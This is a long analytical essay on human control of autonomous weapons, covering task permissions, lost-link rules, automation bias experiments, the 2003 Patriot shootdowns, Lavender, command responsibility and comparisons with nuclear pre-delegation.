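A weapon's mode can also change without anyone selecting a new one. Miller, a US Army lawyer, wants commanders to be able to set in advance whether a supervised weapon stops attacking or carries on with its mission if jamming cuts it off from its supervisor. If it carries on, the enemy's jammer has in effect switched it to automatic. The setting for a lost link therefore needs the same permission as automatic mode. Otherwise, the commander could evade the rule about the town by leaving the munitions under supervision, setting them to carry on if they lost contact, and waiting for the enemy to jam them.

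Records matter more for detecting unauthorised delegation than unauthorised use, because the attack itself may look blameless. A log of only the launch and the hit at 02:40 would show a commander with authority to attack destroying a legitimate target. The log must also record who assigned which task to which munition, in what mode, with which software, and on whose approval. Headquarters could then discover the breach even if it had done no harm.

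Such a list covers only the tasks someone thought to write down, and a phrase like "attack radars" can conceal how much judgment it takes to recognise a radar. Commanders under pressure will also ask for blanket permissions, and a headquarters that grants them removes the safeguard without breaking any rule.

### Chains of machines and changes of software

Permissions are harder to apply when a machine passes tasks to other machines. Suppose one munition in a group has the best camera, so it finds the radars and assigns them to the others. It is permitted to attack radars of types A and B. A second munition is permitted to attack only type A, because its older software confuses type B with crane lorries. If the first munition assigns the second a type B radar, it delegates an attack that the second is not permitted to make. This can happen even though every message between them is genuine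 and no person has broken a rule.

A sensible rule is that a task passed along a chain should carry only the permissions that every machine in the chain holds. In this case, that leaves only type A. Adding another machine can then narrow the chain's permissions but never widen them. Each message should also identify the person who gave the original task, because otherwise investigators may trace an attack back through several machines without finding anyone who can answer for it.

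A commander who has permitted munitions to share locations has not necessarily permitted them to accept one another's identifications. Suppose each munition misidentifies one object in ten. If the leader sends only a location and the second munition checks the object itself, both will be wrong one time in a hundred, provided their errors are independent. If the second munition accepts the leader's identification of the object as a radar, the error rate stays at one in ten, and a single mistake could send several munitions at the same civilian vehicle.

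A software update can widen a delegation even though the commander's order stays the same. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) quotes a 2012 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, that described the software of autonomous systems as embodying the "designed limits on the actions and decisions delegated to the computer". On that description, changing those limits changes the delegation. Suppose the old version referred any unrecognised radar type to an operator, while the new version attacks anything it rates as similar enough to a radar. A commander who enters the same order as last week, in the same mode, unknowingly gives the munitions a larger task.

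The permission should therefore apply to a particular version of the software. If an update only helps the munitions recognise the same radars in fog, the permission can continue. If it adds a target type or removes a request for approval, the permission should lapse until the person who granted it has agreed to the change. With learned software, it may be unclear which kind of change an update makes. Testers could run both versions on the same pictures and examine every object the two versions classify differently, but this would reveal only the differences that show up in those pictures.

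The Army came to delegate more to Patriot through both upgrades and habit. From 1988 it upgraded the system to engage short-range ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a crew to handle every step, so automatic mode became useful. Hawley writes that after the Gulf War of 1991, the Army became complacent and relied on that mode without good reason. It also cut the training and experience of its crews. By 2003, what the original guidance had ruled out was normal practice. An Army Research Laboratory review, described in Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*, partly blamed "undisciplined automation", in which designers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance. Operators are then left with whatever the designers did not automate, although nobody has decided that those are the right tasks for people.

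### Approval in name only

The commander could also have kept the rule about the town and told her operator to clear the queue quickly. If he approved each picture within a second or two, the log would show a human decision for every attack, but the munitions' software would in effect have made those decisions. Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes it as the chief danger in military AI, ahead of any flaw in the technology itself.

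In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, Sharkey, who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, ranks five levels of control. In the best, a person with full knowledge of the situation deliberates about the target. It could also be acceptable for her to choose from several targets that the computer suggests, if she has time to consider whether any of them is lawful. Sharkey rejects full autonomy and two designs that keep a person involved, one in which she approves a single suggestion and one in which she has a short time to veto an attack. He cites an experiment by Missy Cummings with an interface for managing Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, the accuracy of operators who only had to approve it fell significantly.

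This is good evidence against that interface, but it does not show that approving a single suggestion is always a formality. An operator with a clear picture, a second source and a minute to think may well catch a mistake. Whether her approval is a formality depends on how often people in her position follow bad advice.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran the largest experiment on this question in a military setting. They recruited 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using features such as tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds and part of the aircraft was hidden. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human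 analyst, chosen at random and described as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was also right or wrong at random. Participants could then keep their answer or switch.

The researchers scored participants on their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. Those with the lowest scores switched after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with moderate scores and 16 per cent for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and more knowledge corrects this.

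The result supports training, but it measures reliance rather than error, since switching could be a mistake or a correction. It is also unclear how much reliance was sensible. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing. Someone performing at that level has a decent reason to follow an algorithm they are told has been extensively tested.

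Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) separate the errors in a newer study, *What is Human in Judgment?*. In May 2025 they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The comparison covered AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those with right advice, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 per cent. In a statistical model of only the trials with wrong advice, the estimated chance of following it was about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the comparison group.

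The cadets switched their answers almost twice as often when the description said the adviser had been extensively tested, whereas the public made almost no distinction. But cadets rejected correct advice about as often as the public did, in 44.4 per cent of trials against 45.1 per cent. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that some of these people may have been confident in their first answer rather than distrustful of the algorithm.

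The cadets' training may explain their results, but the study did not test this by training some cadets and not others. The cadets also recognised the aircraft more often in practice (77 per cent correct, against 52 per cent for the public), although the model adjusted for this. The public had taken the test three years earlier. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

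Neither experiment fully captures approval in name only, because participants had to give their own answer before seeing the advice. An operator who sees a picture already labelled "radar" may never form an opinion of her own. She also works for hours rather than minutes, with a machine that is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A more reliable machine may therefore get less scrutiny when it is wrong. The experiments suggest that making the operator record what she sees before the screen shows the software's answer could reduce these errors.

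Workload adds to the problem. According to Kahn and colleagues, an American unit using the Maven Smart System, a targeting tool that grew out of Project Maven, needed twenty people to match the performance of a targeting cell with over two thousand support staff in the 2003 Iraq war. Much of the reduction in staff may come from automating clerical work. But if the twenty people approve as many targets as the larger cell did, each has about a hundred times as many to consider.

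Time alone is a poor measure of whether an operator's approval is real. She may need only three seconds to see that a picture shows a bus, and an hour will not help her if the picture is a blur. Testers could instead mix 100 pictures of radars and 100 of other vehicles into her queue. If she rejects ten radars and ninety other vehicles, she is contributing a judgment, but if she rejects five of each, she is not distinguishing between them and her approval adds only delay. A headquarters could set a minimum score on this test and treat the munitions as automatic whenever their operators fell below it.

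Keeping a decision with a person does not ensure that it is made well, because people can also err by overruling the machine. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

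### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 22 March 2003 an American Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes on radar, heading straight for the battery. The Tornado's identification system had a fault unknown to its crew, so it did not respond to Patriot's identification signals. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and launched in self-defence. The British inquiry found that they had complied with their rules of engagement. US Central Command reached the same conclusion, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

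This case belongs under authorised use and permitted delegation. The crew were entitled to fire at an incoming missile, and the Army allowed them to leave the classification to Patriot and trained them to trust it. Hawley's account suggests that the system was in automatic mode, while according to the British summary, the crew launched the Patriot missile. The case belongs in the same category either way, because the Army accepted both modes by then.

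The fault was in what the Army permitted, so even a perfect system of task permissions would have let this launch go ahead. The British inquiry found that Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were far too broad, because they covered such missiles from all over the world rather than just the ones Iraq might have. It also judged that the rules of engagement were not robust enough to protect friendly aircraft. The crew's training had focused on generic threats and spent too little time on false alarms. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The inquiry also lists "autonomous" operation as a contributory factor, meaning that the battery was isolated. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it had to contact its headquarters through a neighbouring battery.

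The loss of a US Navy F-18 soon afterwards is harder to classify. It followed an order to bring launchers to "ready". Hawley adds that there was no enemy missile, and that radar interference had created a false track of one. The Patriot interceptor flew towards the supposed ballistic missile, switched on its own seeker, and found the F-18.

This was both unauthorised delegation and unauthorised use. By putting the launchers on standby, commanders had taken the decision to fire away from the machine until someone deliberately gave it back. The tactical director gave it back by accident. The use was unauthorised because neither he nor anyone else entitled to order an engagement had done so. The delegation defeated the purpose of the arrangement, though its wording arguably permitted it, since the batteries were still in automatic mode with their commanders' approval and the director was entitled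 to ready the launchers.

SpaceNews reported that, between these two losses, a Patriot battery also locked on to an American F-16. The table excludes this close call because a lock-on is not yet a use of the weapon, but a permission system should record such events.

The military's main response concerned use rather than delegation. After the F-18 shootdown, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to engage anything without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This changed who could order a launch, but not which tasks the crew could leave to the machine. The Army did address delegation, by adding oversight of decisions to engage and teaching crews how to question the system's classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still not much longer, and that similar errors occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

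He is also sceptical of the requirement that such systems stay under "positive human control", a phrase he says nobody has clearly defined. In his experience, officials consider the requirement met if there is "a warm body at the system's control station". He argues that an automated system with a badly trained crew is fully automated in practice. But nominal control is not inevitable. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares Patriot with the Navy's Aegis and attributes the two services' different uses of similar tools to their training, processes and policies.

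### Lavender

Lavender is a system that the Israeli military used to help find suspected militants in Gaza. It is not an autonomous weapon, because people ordered and carried out the strikes. It matters here because of a dispute over whether those people were really deciding whom to attack.

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the army had given sweeping approval to use Lavender's lists of suspects without requiring a thorough check of each name. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources and said analysts had to examine every target independently.

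Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. Relying on a later Washington Post investigation, they write that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that human commanders had chosen to accept under Israel's rules of engagement. They make this point in a footnote and leave the wider controversy aside.

If the military's account is right, the analysts kept the decision, and Lavender belongs under authorised use and permitted delegation. If +972 and Local Call are right, the classification depends on which rules count. The army had approved the practice, so the analysts did not exceed their permission. But the law of war requires commanders to do everything feasible to verify a target, and a 20-second check of someone's sex falls far short of that. On this view, the army could not validly permit the delegation, so those who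 approved the practice, not the analysts, made an unauthorised delegation. Kahn and colleagues' reading also points to the senior commanders, because they set the confidence level. The public evidence does not settle which account is correct. Settling it would require records of what each analyst saw, how long they spent, and how often they rejected a name.

### Who answers for a wrongful delegation?

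Command responsibility is a legal doctrine that makes commanders criminally liable for some crimes of their subordinates. It applies if a commander knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Wrongful delegation is not itself one of those crimes. If the commander's munition destroys only the radar near the town, the army can discipline her for breaking its rules, but no war crime has occurred. If the munition kills people in a bread van, investigators will ask whether she is also criminally liable.

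A commander who meant to kill civilians is guilty as a perpetrator, whatever weapon she used. The international law specialists Buchan and Tsagourias consider a harder case, in which a commander sends an autonomous weapon into a complex setting where it chooses its own targets. She neither intended the crime nor knew that it would happen, and the International Criminal Court does not treat recklessness as sufficient for guilt. Buchan and Tsagourias therefore propose treating the weapon as her subordinate. Like a soldier, it acts within a system of command that limits what it may do, although the commander controls it by technical rather than personal means.

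Buchan and Tsagourias write about cyber weapons, using the example of Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant and could not communicate with its operators once inside. Their argument extends readily to munitions, and it has the advantage of making supervision a duty that comes with delegation. But the doctrine of command responsibility requires a crime by the subordinate, such as a soldier shooting civilians on purpose. A munition that misclassifies a van has no intention, so it is difficult to say what crime the commander failed to prevent.

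Miller puts more weight on what the commander did before and after the attack. She must understand what testing has shown the weapon can do, be able to limit at least where and when it operates, and investigate if it does something unexpected. If she skipped reasonable precautions, she may be criminally liable. If her superiors misled her about the weapon's reliability, they may be responsible instead, unless she should have realised this. On this approach, breaking a rule on delegation would count heavily against her, because the rule set out a reasonable precaution.

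Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar whose argument Miller discusses, sees a loophole. A commander who uses a well-tested weapon for its proper purpose and takes every reasonable precaution is not liable if the weapon does something nobody could have foreseen. Miller replies that this is true of all military technology. For example, a guidance fault can send a satellite-guided bomb into a house without making anyone a criminal. In his view, a commander can use this excuse only once, because after the first accident the commander has to investigate and can no longer call the problem unforeseeable.

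His reply works well for a fault that recurs in the same form. It is weaker for learned software, which may mistake a van for a radar one month and a crane for one the next. If the foreseeable problem is "this munition confuses vans with radars", the crane accident is new. If it is "this munition makes errors in surroundings where nobody has tested it", the commander should have expected the crane accident, and arguably the van accident too. The broader description is fairer to the victims, and it is reasonable to hold commanders to it because such software is well known to be brittle. Miller adds that investigators must be able to find out why the software acted as it did. Otherwise commanders will probably have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it.

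The Patriot cases raise a different worry, that whoever was nearest the controls will be blamed. An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director in the F-18 case because he had not called off the interceptor after launch. Hawley thought this unwarranted, accused the board of hindsight, and argued that in both shootdowns the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if standing procedures for decision-support software require people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the senior officers who wrote the procedures are at fault.

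Responsibility should therefore follow the act of delegation rather than the last human action before the attack. The commander who knowingly switched to automatic near the town should answer for that, and so should a superior who knew that his officers often did this and let it continue. If an update widened the munitions' task without the commander's knowledge, the main responsibility belongs to the official who approved it without warning her. If operators approved every picture because headquarters demanded 500 decisions in a shift, headquarters delegated those decisions. The military can discipline all of these people, but criminal law will probably reach fewer of them because prosecutors would have to prove what each one knew or should have known.

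## Why can more of one kind of control mean less of the other?

When the commander of the radar mission cannot reach a munition, its software follows a default chosen by its designers, and any default will sometimes be wrong. Under a release rule, the munition finds a radar and waits for a confirming order before attacking, whereas under a recall rule it attacks unless it receives a cancelling order. A broken radio link therefore damages a different kind of control in each case, because the commander loses the ability to order an attack under the release rule and the ability to cancel one under the recall rule.

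### Silence under the two rules

| Situation | Release rule | Recall rule |
|---|---|---|
| She wants the attack and the link works | Attack | Attack |
| She wants the attack and the link fails | No attack: positive control fails | Attack |
| She has cancelled and the link works | No attack | No attack |
| She has cancelled and the link fails | No attack | Attack: negative control fails |

The rules give different results only when the link fails. The release rule then prevents unwanted attacks but also blocks some wanted ones, while the recall rule lets wanted attacks proceed along with some unwanted ones. A missed cancellation is also a failure of positive control. A commander who chooses the recall rule accepts that risk to make her attack orders more dependable.

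If the link fails 30 per cent of the time, the release rule blocks 30 per cent of valid attacks, and the recall rule fails to stop 30 per cent of cancelled ones. All the figures in this example are invented.

With twelve munitions, it also matters why the links fail. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one munition misses a recall is

1 − 0.7¹² ≈ 98.6 per cent.

If a single jammer has a 30 per cent chance of blocking all the links and otherwise blocks none, an average of 3.6 munitions miss the recall, the same as when the links fail independently. Independent failures cause some unwanted attacks in almost every cancelled mission, while the jammer causes them in only three missions out of ten, but in those all twelve munitions attack.

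If a single explosion would break the 03:30 ceasefire, independent link failures are much worse for the commander than the jammer, which would block all twelve links 30 per cent of the time. Independent failures remain worse if she could explain away two explosions, because more than two munitions would miss the recall about 75 per cent of the time. If she could explain away six explosions but not twelve, the jammer is worse, because more than six independent links would fail only about 4 per cent of the time. Under a release rule, independent links are better whenever one munition is enough to destroy the radar, because at least one of the twelve will almost certainly receive the order, whereas the jammer would stop the whole attack 30 per cent of the time.

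A radio that is adequate for ordering an attack may be far too unreliable for calling one off, which requires stopping every munition. For a 99 per cent chance that all twelve receive a recall over independent links, each link can fail no more than about once in 1,200 attempts.

### When is it better to attack in silence?

Let *q* be the chance that the commander has cancelled the attack, *B* the value of a valid attack, and *C* the harm of an unwanted one. A munition that attacks in silence achieves *B* with probability 1 − *q* and causes *C* with probability *q*. A munition that holds achieves nothing and harms nobody. Attacking in silence is therefore better only if

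(1 − *q*)*B* > *qC*.

This condition does not depend on how often the link fails, so a more reliable link reduces the loss under either rule but does not change which rule has the smaller loss. Suppose *q* is 0.05 and 300 of 1,000 munitions lose their links. Of those 300, 285 have orders that still stand and 15 have orders that the commander has cancelled. The release rule prevents the 285 valid attacks, and the recall rule allows the 15 unwanted ones. If only 100 munitions lost their links, the figures would be 95 and 5. The ratio is 19 to 1 in both cases, so the recall rule is better only if *C* is less than 19*B*.

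The threshold falls sharply as *q* rises, from 99*B* when the chance of cancellation is 1 per cent to 4*B* at 20 per cent and *B* at 50 per cent. A commander who launches while diplomats are close to agreeing a ceasefire should therefore be far more reluctant to use a recall rule than one who launches during a battle that nobody expects to end that night.

### What the model omits

The relevant value of *q* is the chance of cancellation among munitions that have lost contact, which may be higher than the average. Suppose friendly troops advance into the square sooner than planned, with jammers on their vehicles for protection against enemy drones. The commander now has a reason to cancel, but the jammers block the cancellation. If *q* is 5 per cent overall but 20 per cent when the links are down, the threshold falls from 19*B* to 4*B*.

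The enemy can also adapt his jamming to the rule. Jamming saves his radar under a release rule, but under a recall rule it only blocks cancellations that might have saved it. Suppose he jams enough to break 60 per cent of the links under a release rule, but leaves the failure rate at 30 per cent under a recall rule. The failure rates then no longer cancel out. Out of 1,000 munitions, 570 valid attacks are lost under the release rule and 15 unwanted ones go ahead under the recall rule, so the threshold doubles to 38*B*.

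The formula also assumes that each munition adds its own harm. If the first explosion breaks the ceasefire and eleven more make no difference, *C* is the harm from the whole mission. The recall rule is then better only if *C* is less than about 6 times the combined value of all twelve attacks, assuming the links fail independently. The threshold rises to 19 times that value if one jammer blocks all the links together.

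A more serious omission is that *B* and *C* have no common unit and affect different people. The pilots who cross the area safely get the benefit, and whoever is near the munition when it explodes suffers the harm. The commander may not know whether *C* is ten times *B* or a hundred times, and with *q* at 0.05 those two estimates lead to opposite rules. Some attacks are also unlawful however valuable they would be, so the formula can at most help her choose a rule for attacks that are otherwise permissible.

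### Lost-link behaviour in practice

Engineers can give a munition more options than attacking or holding. *Commander's Intent for Machines* (Corbett, 2025), a Modern War Institute article, describes a fictional reconnaissance mission in which jamming cuts off a group of small drones. Each drone reverts to tasks its unit loaded before launch. It searches a list of areas in order for listed enemy systems and works out the coordinates of any it finds. It then flies back to where it lost the link, and on towards its operator, until it regains contact and can send the coordinates. Corbett, a US Army officer, wrote that the necessary techniques existed separately but no single military drone combined them.

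The release rule loses less of the attack's value if the munition can fly back into contact. Suppose the munition always regains contact this way, but the delay reduces the value of the attack to 60 per cent of *B*. Only the other 40 per cent then depends on attacking while out of contact, so with *q* at 0.05 the threshold for the recall rule falls from 19*B* to 7.6*B*. If the aircraft are already overhead when the munition gets back into range, the delayed attack may be worth nothing, in which case the threshold returns to 19*B*.

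The 2012 Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons, replaced by a new version in 2023, treated new targets differently from those an operator had already selected. It required that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, which attack only what an operator has selected, not select and engage new targets by themselves if they lost communications. The clause did not stop them from continuing towards a target already selected. This distinction is reasonable because an operator who picked out a particular tank ten seconds ago is unlikely to have changed her mind, so *q* is small, whereas for a target that nobody has seen, there is no decision to carry out.

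Some weapons in service can continue an attack after losing contact with their operators. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reports that early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could pursue a selected target after losing their data link. In Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the target groups on their screens, but the drones could adjust their course and find targets with onboard vision if the signal failed.

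Other weapons may go further. Ukrainian intelligence has described the V2U, a Russian loitering munition, as autonomous, and it can reportedly select and attack targets without radio control. A 2021 United Nations report on the civil war in Libya described a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, attacking convoys and retreating forces without a data connection to its operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone was fully autonomous, but its manufacturer disputes this. A commander choosing a recall rule would most want to know how often these weapons have struck something their operators would have spared, but public accounts do not appear to record this for any of them.

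The strongest military objection to holding fire is that an enemy who knows the rule will jam continuously and create a sanctuary. In his Modern War Institute article, Oktenli replies that the enemy will jam anyway, and that a weapon that keeps full permission to attack when its evidence is poor has not defeated the jamming. He proposes that designers decide beforehand what a cut-off weapon may still do. It might lose permission to attack but still navigate, follow a target, relay data or go home. Or it might keep permission to attack some kinds of target if several independent sensors agree, but need fresh confirmation from outside to attack others.

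His proposal makes a jammed munition more useful, but it only partly answers the objection. The enemy needs his radar to survive until 04:00, and a munition that only tracks it until then does not protect the aircraft. Jamming does give the enemy a sanctuary for targets that require outside confirmation, and the commander has to decide whether to accept that.

### Centralised and delegated nuclear command

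Nuclear forces face a similar choice, with much greater harm at stake. Under centralised, or assertive, command, units that hear nothing from the leadership cannot fire, which resembles a release rule. Under delegated command, they can fire without hearing anything. This resembles a recall rule, though less closely, because officers who are cut off may also decide not to fire.

In *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, Arceneaux (2023) sorts states by when they delegate, as Narang does. He calls states delegative if they delegate in peacetime, conditional if they delegate early in a crisis, and assertive if they wait until late in one. Like Narang, he classes North Korea as conditional and China as assertive, and he adds Russia to the conditional group.

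Arceneaux considers assertive control the least dangerous in a crisis, because units in the field don't have usable weapons. But it increases the risk that the state will be unable to respond to a first strike. Conditional control largely avoids the peacetime risks of delegation, but crews receive assembled weapons just as information becomes unreliable, and political leaders lose some of their oversight. An adversary who sees the preparations may also think an attack is coming and strike first. He argues that if NATO or Ukraine merely approached one of Russia's red lines, Russia might begin to prepare its weapons, which would raise the risk of nuclear use before anyone had crossed the line.

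Narang describes how, if Pakistan delegated control of its short-range nuclear missiles, each brigadier with a battery would have to judge whether the state's existence was under threat if India's army advanced and communications failed. Pakistan might then have ten red lines instead of one. Delegation weakens negative control, but Narang notes that it may also strengthen deterrence, since an invader cannot count on the leadership in Islamabad to hold every battery back. A state may therefore choose to give up some negative control. An army could conceivably do the same with autonomous weapons by making it known that nobody could call them off.

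The balance can also differ within one country. Narang suggests that India might keep tight control of its land-based missiles until late in a war but give up much of that control over a submarine as soon as it sails. British submarines already carry everything their crews need to launch. According to Arceneaux, Britain declined American coded locks for its weapons and relied on the professionalism of its forces. Pakistan refused them too, because it feared that the United States would build in a way to disable its weapons. Pakistan saw a negative control from a foreign supplier as a threat to its positive control.

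This evidence supports the logic of the trade-off more strongly than it supports any estimate of the risks. Feaver's *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations* (winter 1992–93) proposed a deductive framework because reliable data on these nations' command systems were scarce. Later scholars have more cases and documents, but none has observed a state hand out its nuclear weapons and then fight a nuclear war.

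### Authority granted in advance

Pre-delegation gives a subordinate the authority to use a weapon later under stated conditions, which is separate from the ability to fire it. Feaver and the cyber specialist Kenneth Geers recount in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* that President Eisenhower authorised the armed forces in 1957 to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances if there was no time for a decision by the president or someone empowered to act for him. Between his administration and Gerald Ford's, up to seven senior commanders held such authority. In 1976 the United States reportedly planned to revoke some or all of it, and the public does not know whether any remains.

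The main benefit of pre-delegation is that an enemy cannot disarm the country by killing its president or cutting communications. It also keeps the chain of command legally intact, since the commander is carrying out the president's instructions, and the president can take control again if contact returns. Pre-delegation is also far cheaper than building communications that would survive any attack. A recall rule has a similar appeal for an army that cannot afford jam-resistant radios for all its munitions.

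The commander must hold everything needed to give a valid order, so a coded lock that only the president could open would defeat the purpose. Feaver and Geers conclude that she must be able to make an unauthorised launch look authorised to everyone below her. Negative control then depends on her integrity and on how she interprets the conditions. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay of Strategic Air Command told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. He believed he had authority to act if a surprise attack destroyed Washington, but in the situation he described, Washington would have been intact and the government there could still have given him an order.

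The conditions may also be badly written. A plan called Furtherance provided in some circumstances for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. In October 1968 Lyndon Johnson's advisers recommended changes that would allow a response against only one of them and rule out a nuclear response to a conventional attack. The earlier instructions had apparently not made enough allowance for an attack by only one of the two countries. A munition's mission file can contain the same kind of mistake, with no officer on board to notice it.

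Feaver and Geers find a stronger case for pre-delegating defensive weapons, such as nuclear-tipped missiles for use against bombers. These weapons were useful only for a short time, and they would have exploded mostly in American and Canadian airspace, so they were less likely to escalate the war than strikes on enemy territory. Eisenhower still worried about the effect on allies, whose territory the explosions would threaten.

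In *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System*, Davis (2019), a former Pentagon official, proposes for discussion allowing pre-delegation only as an option under high or extreme alert. He reasons that a response to a surprise nuclear attack could wait for many hours while the government restored presidential control and deliberated. In the model, holding fire loses little in this case because a delayed response keeps most of its value. The proposal depends on enough weapons and leaders surviving the first attack. The radar mission does not allow such a delay, because the munitions are of no use after the aircraft have passed.

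### How well does the nuclear comparison fit?

Feaver and Geers tested whether experience with nuclear weapons applied to cyber conflict. They found similarities in speed, surprise and the need for specialised skills, but important differences in how easily a victim can identify the attacker and how much damage an attack does. Autonomous weapons also differ from nuclear ones in several ways that affect the balance between the two kinds of control.

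Autonomous weapons are far more numerous than nuclear weapons. Corbett notes that Russia and Ukraine have both prioritized producing small drones by the hundreds of thousands, though human operators fly most of them. Suppose an army launches 100,000 autonomous munitions in a year and tries to cancel 5 per cent of the attacks, but one cancellation in a hundred doesn't get through. It will carry out 50 attacks it tried to cancel. Davis calls for a zero-tolerance mindset in managing nuclear weapons, but an army with that many autonomous munitions will have to decide how many failures it can tolerate and who has the authority to accept that number.

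Each munition also does much less damage than a nuclear weapon, so *C* is smaller and a recall rule is easier to defend. But the munitions are cheaper and easier to replace. If the commander can send another in ten minutes, she loses little when the first holds fire, which favours the release rule unless the target will soon be gone.

The nuclear comparison is weaker in some settings because of speed. Pre-delegation gives a person authority to decide, but Feaver and Geers argue that a cyberattack may do its damage before even a local commander can evaluate the evidence, so some defensive responses will have to be automatic. Defence against incoming missiles raises the same problem. The 2012 American directive allowed human-supervised autonomous weapons to defend bases and crewed vehicles against attacks too sudden or numerous for people to handle, as long as the weapons did not select people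 as targets. The case for pre-delegating nuclear weapons was likewise stronger for defensive ones. The argument from speed does not extend to a munition that searches for radars for two hours, because its commander usually has time to decide, even if she lacks a link to it.

The people in charge are also much more junior than the American commanders with pre-delegated nuclear authority, who were three- and four-star officers. Eisenhower asked his secretary of defense to have those commanders briefed so that they all understood the instructions in the same way, but nobody could do this for every captain with a crate of munitions. Just Security quotes the American company Anduril on teams of cheap autonomous systems under a single operator, who may be more junior still. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the Pentagon's Project Agincourt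 is meant to bring decisions on buying such systems closer to frontline units. Different units may then end up with different munitions and lost-link settings, which would make common rules harder to teach, even though authority to buy a weapon is separate from authority to fire it.

Another difference is that Narang's brigadier, once cut off, can look at the battlefield and decide that the state is not about to fall, whereas a munition that has lost contact can do only what its software provides for. The munition is in some respects more predictable than a frightened officer, because it will not panic or disobey out of anger. But twelve munitions with the same software would share any mistake in it, while twelve brigadiers might reach different conclusions.

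States have never had to fight with their Cold War nuclear procedures, but armies use drones every day. If armies keep records, they can measure how often links fail and how often commanders cancel, and replace the invented 30 and 5 per cent with real figures. The nuclear comparison is therefore most useful for identifying the choice and the ways it can go wrong. It cannot supply the probabilities and is a poor guide to how much failure is tolerable.

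### Measures that improve both kinds of control

The trade-off exists only because links fail, so a more resilient link helps under either rule. If the failure rate falls from 30 to 10 per cent, the release rule blocks a third as many valid attacks and the recall rule lets through a third as many cancelled ones. Nuclear evidence supports this. Narang observes that two very different kinds of state need the best communications: those confident enough to delegate in peacetime, and those, like China, that delegate only at the last moment. States with poor communications have to choose which kind of control to give up.

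A second link helps most if it fails for different reasons from the first. Two independent links that each fail 30 per cent of the time will fail together 9 per cent of the time. If the same jamming causes every failure, they will fail together 30 per cent of the time. A radio paired with a fibre-optic cable or a relay aircraft would therefore be better than two radios on neighbouring frequencies. Davis makes the same point about nuclear command, asking planners to make redundancy important again and avoid common-mode failures, in which one cause disables several systems at once. Even so, commanders cannot count on a link everywhere. American forces are preparing to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications, which an article in War on the Rocks gives as a reason autonomous weapons are increasingly critical.

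A munition also needs a way to detect lost contact. Under a recall rule, it receives nothing whether the commander is content with the attack or has sent a cancellation that failed to arrive. If headquarters sends a short authenticated signal every few seconds, the munition can detect a broken link at once and climb or turn back to restore it while there is still time. When contact returns, an order to stop should take effect immediately, even if the software waits for more evidence before restoring permission to attack.

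A shorter mission window makes it more likely that the order to attack still matches what the commander wants. If reasons to cancel arise at a steady rate, and the chance of one arising within two hours is 5 per cent, the chance within 30 minutes is only about 1.3 per cent. Under the recall rule, unwanted attacks would fall by about three-quarters. The enemy would also have less time to find and jam the munition.

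Just Security gives an example of an outdated order. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that its reconnaissance saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If the drones had arrived within five minutes, the question might not have come up.

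A shorter window can leave the munitions too little time to search. A radar crew that transmits for one minute in every hour could easily stay silent for the whole 30 minutes, and the munitions would find nothing. Shortening the window improves both kinds of control only if the commander can make up for the lost time, for example by launching from closer range or waiting until another sensor has located the radar.

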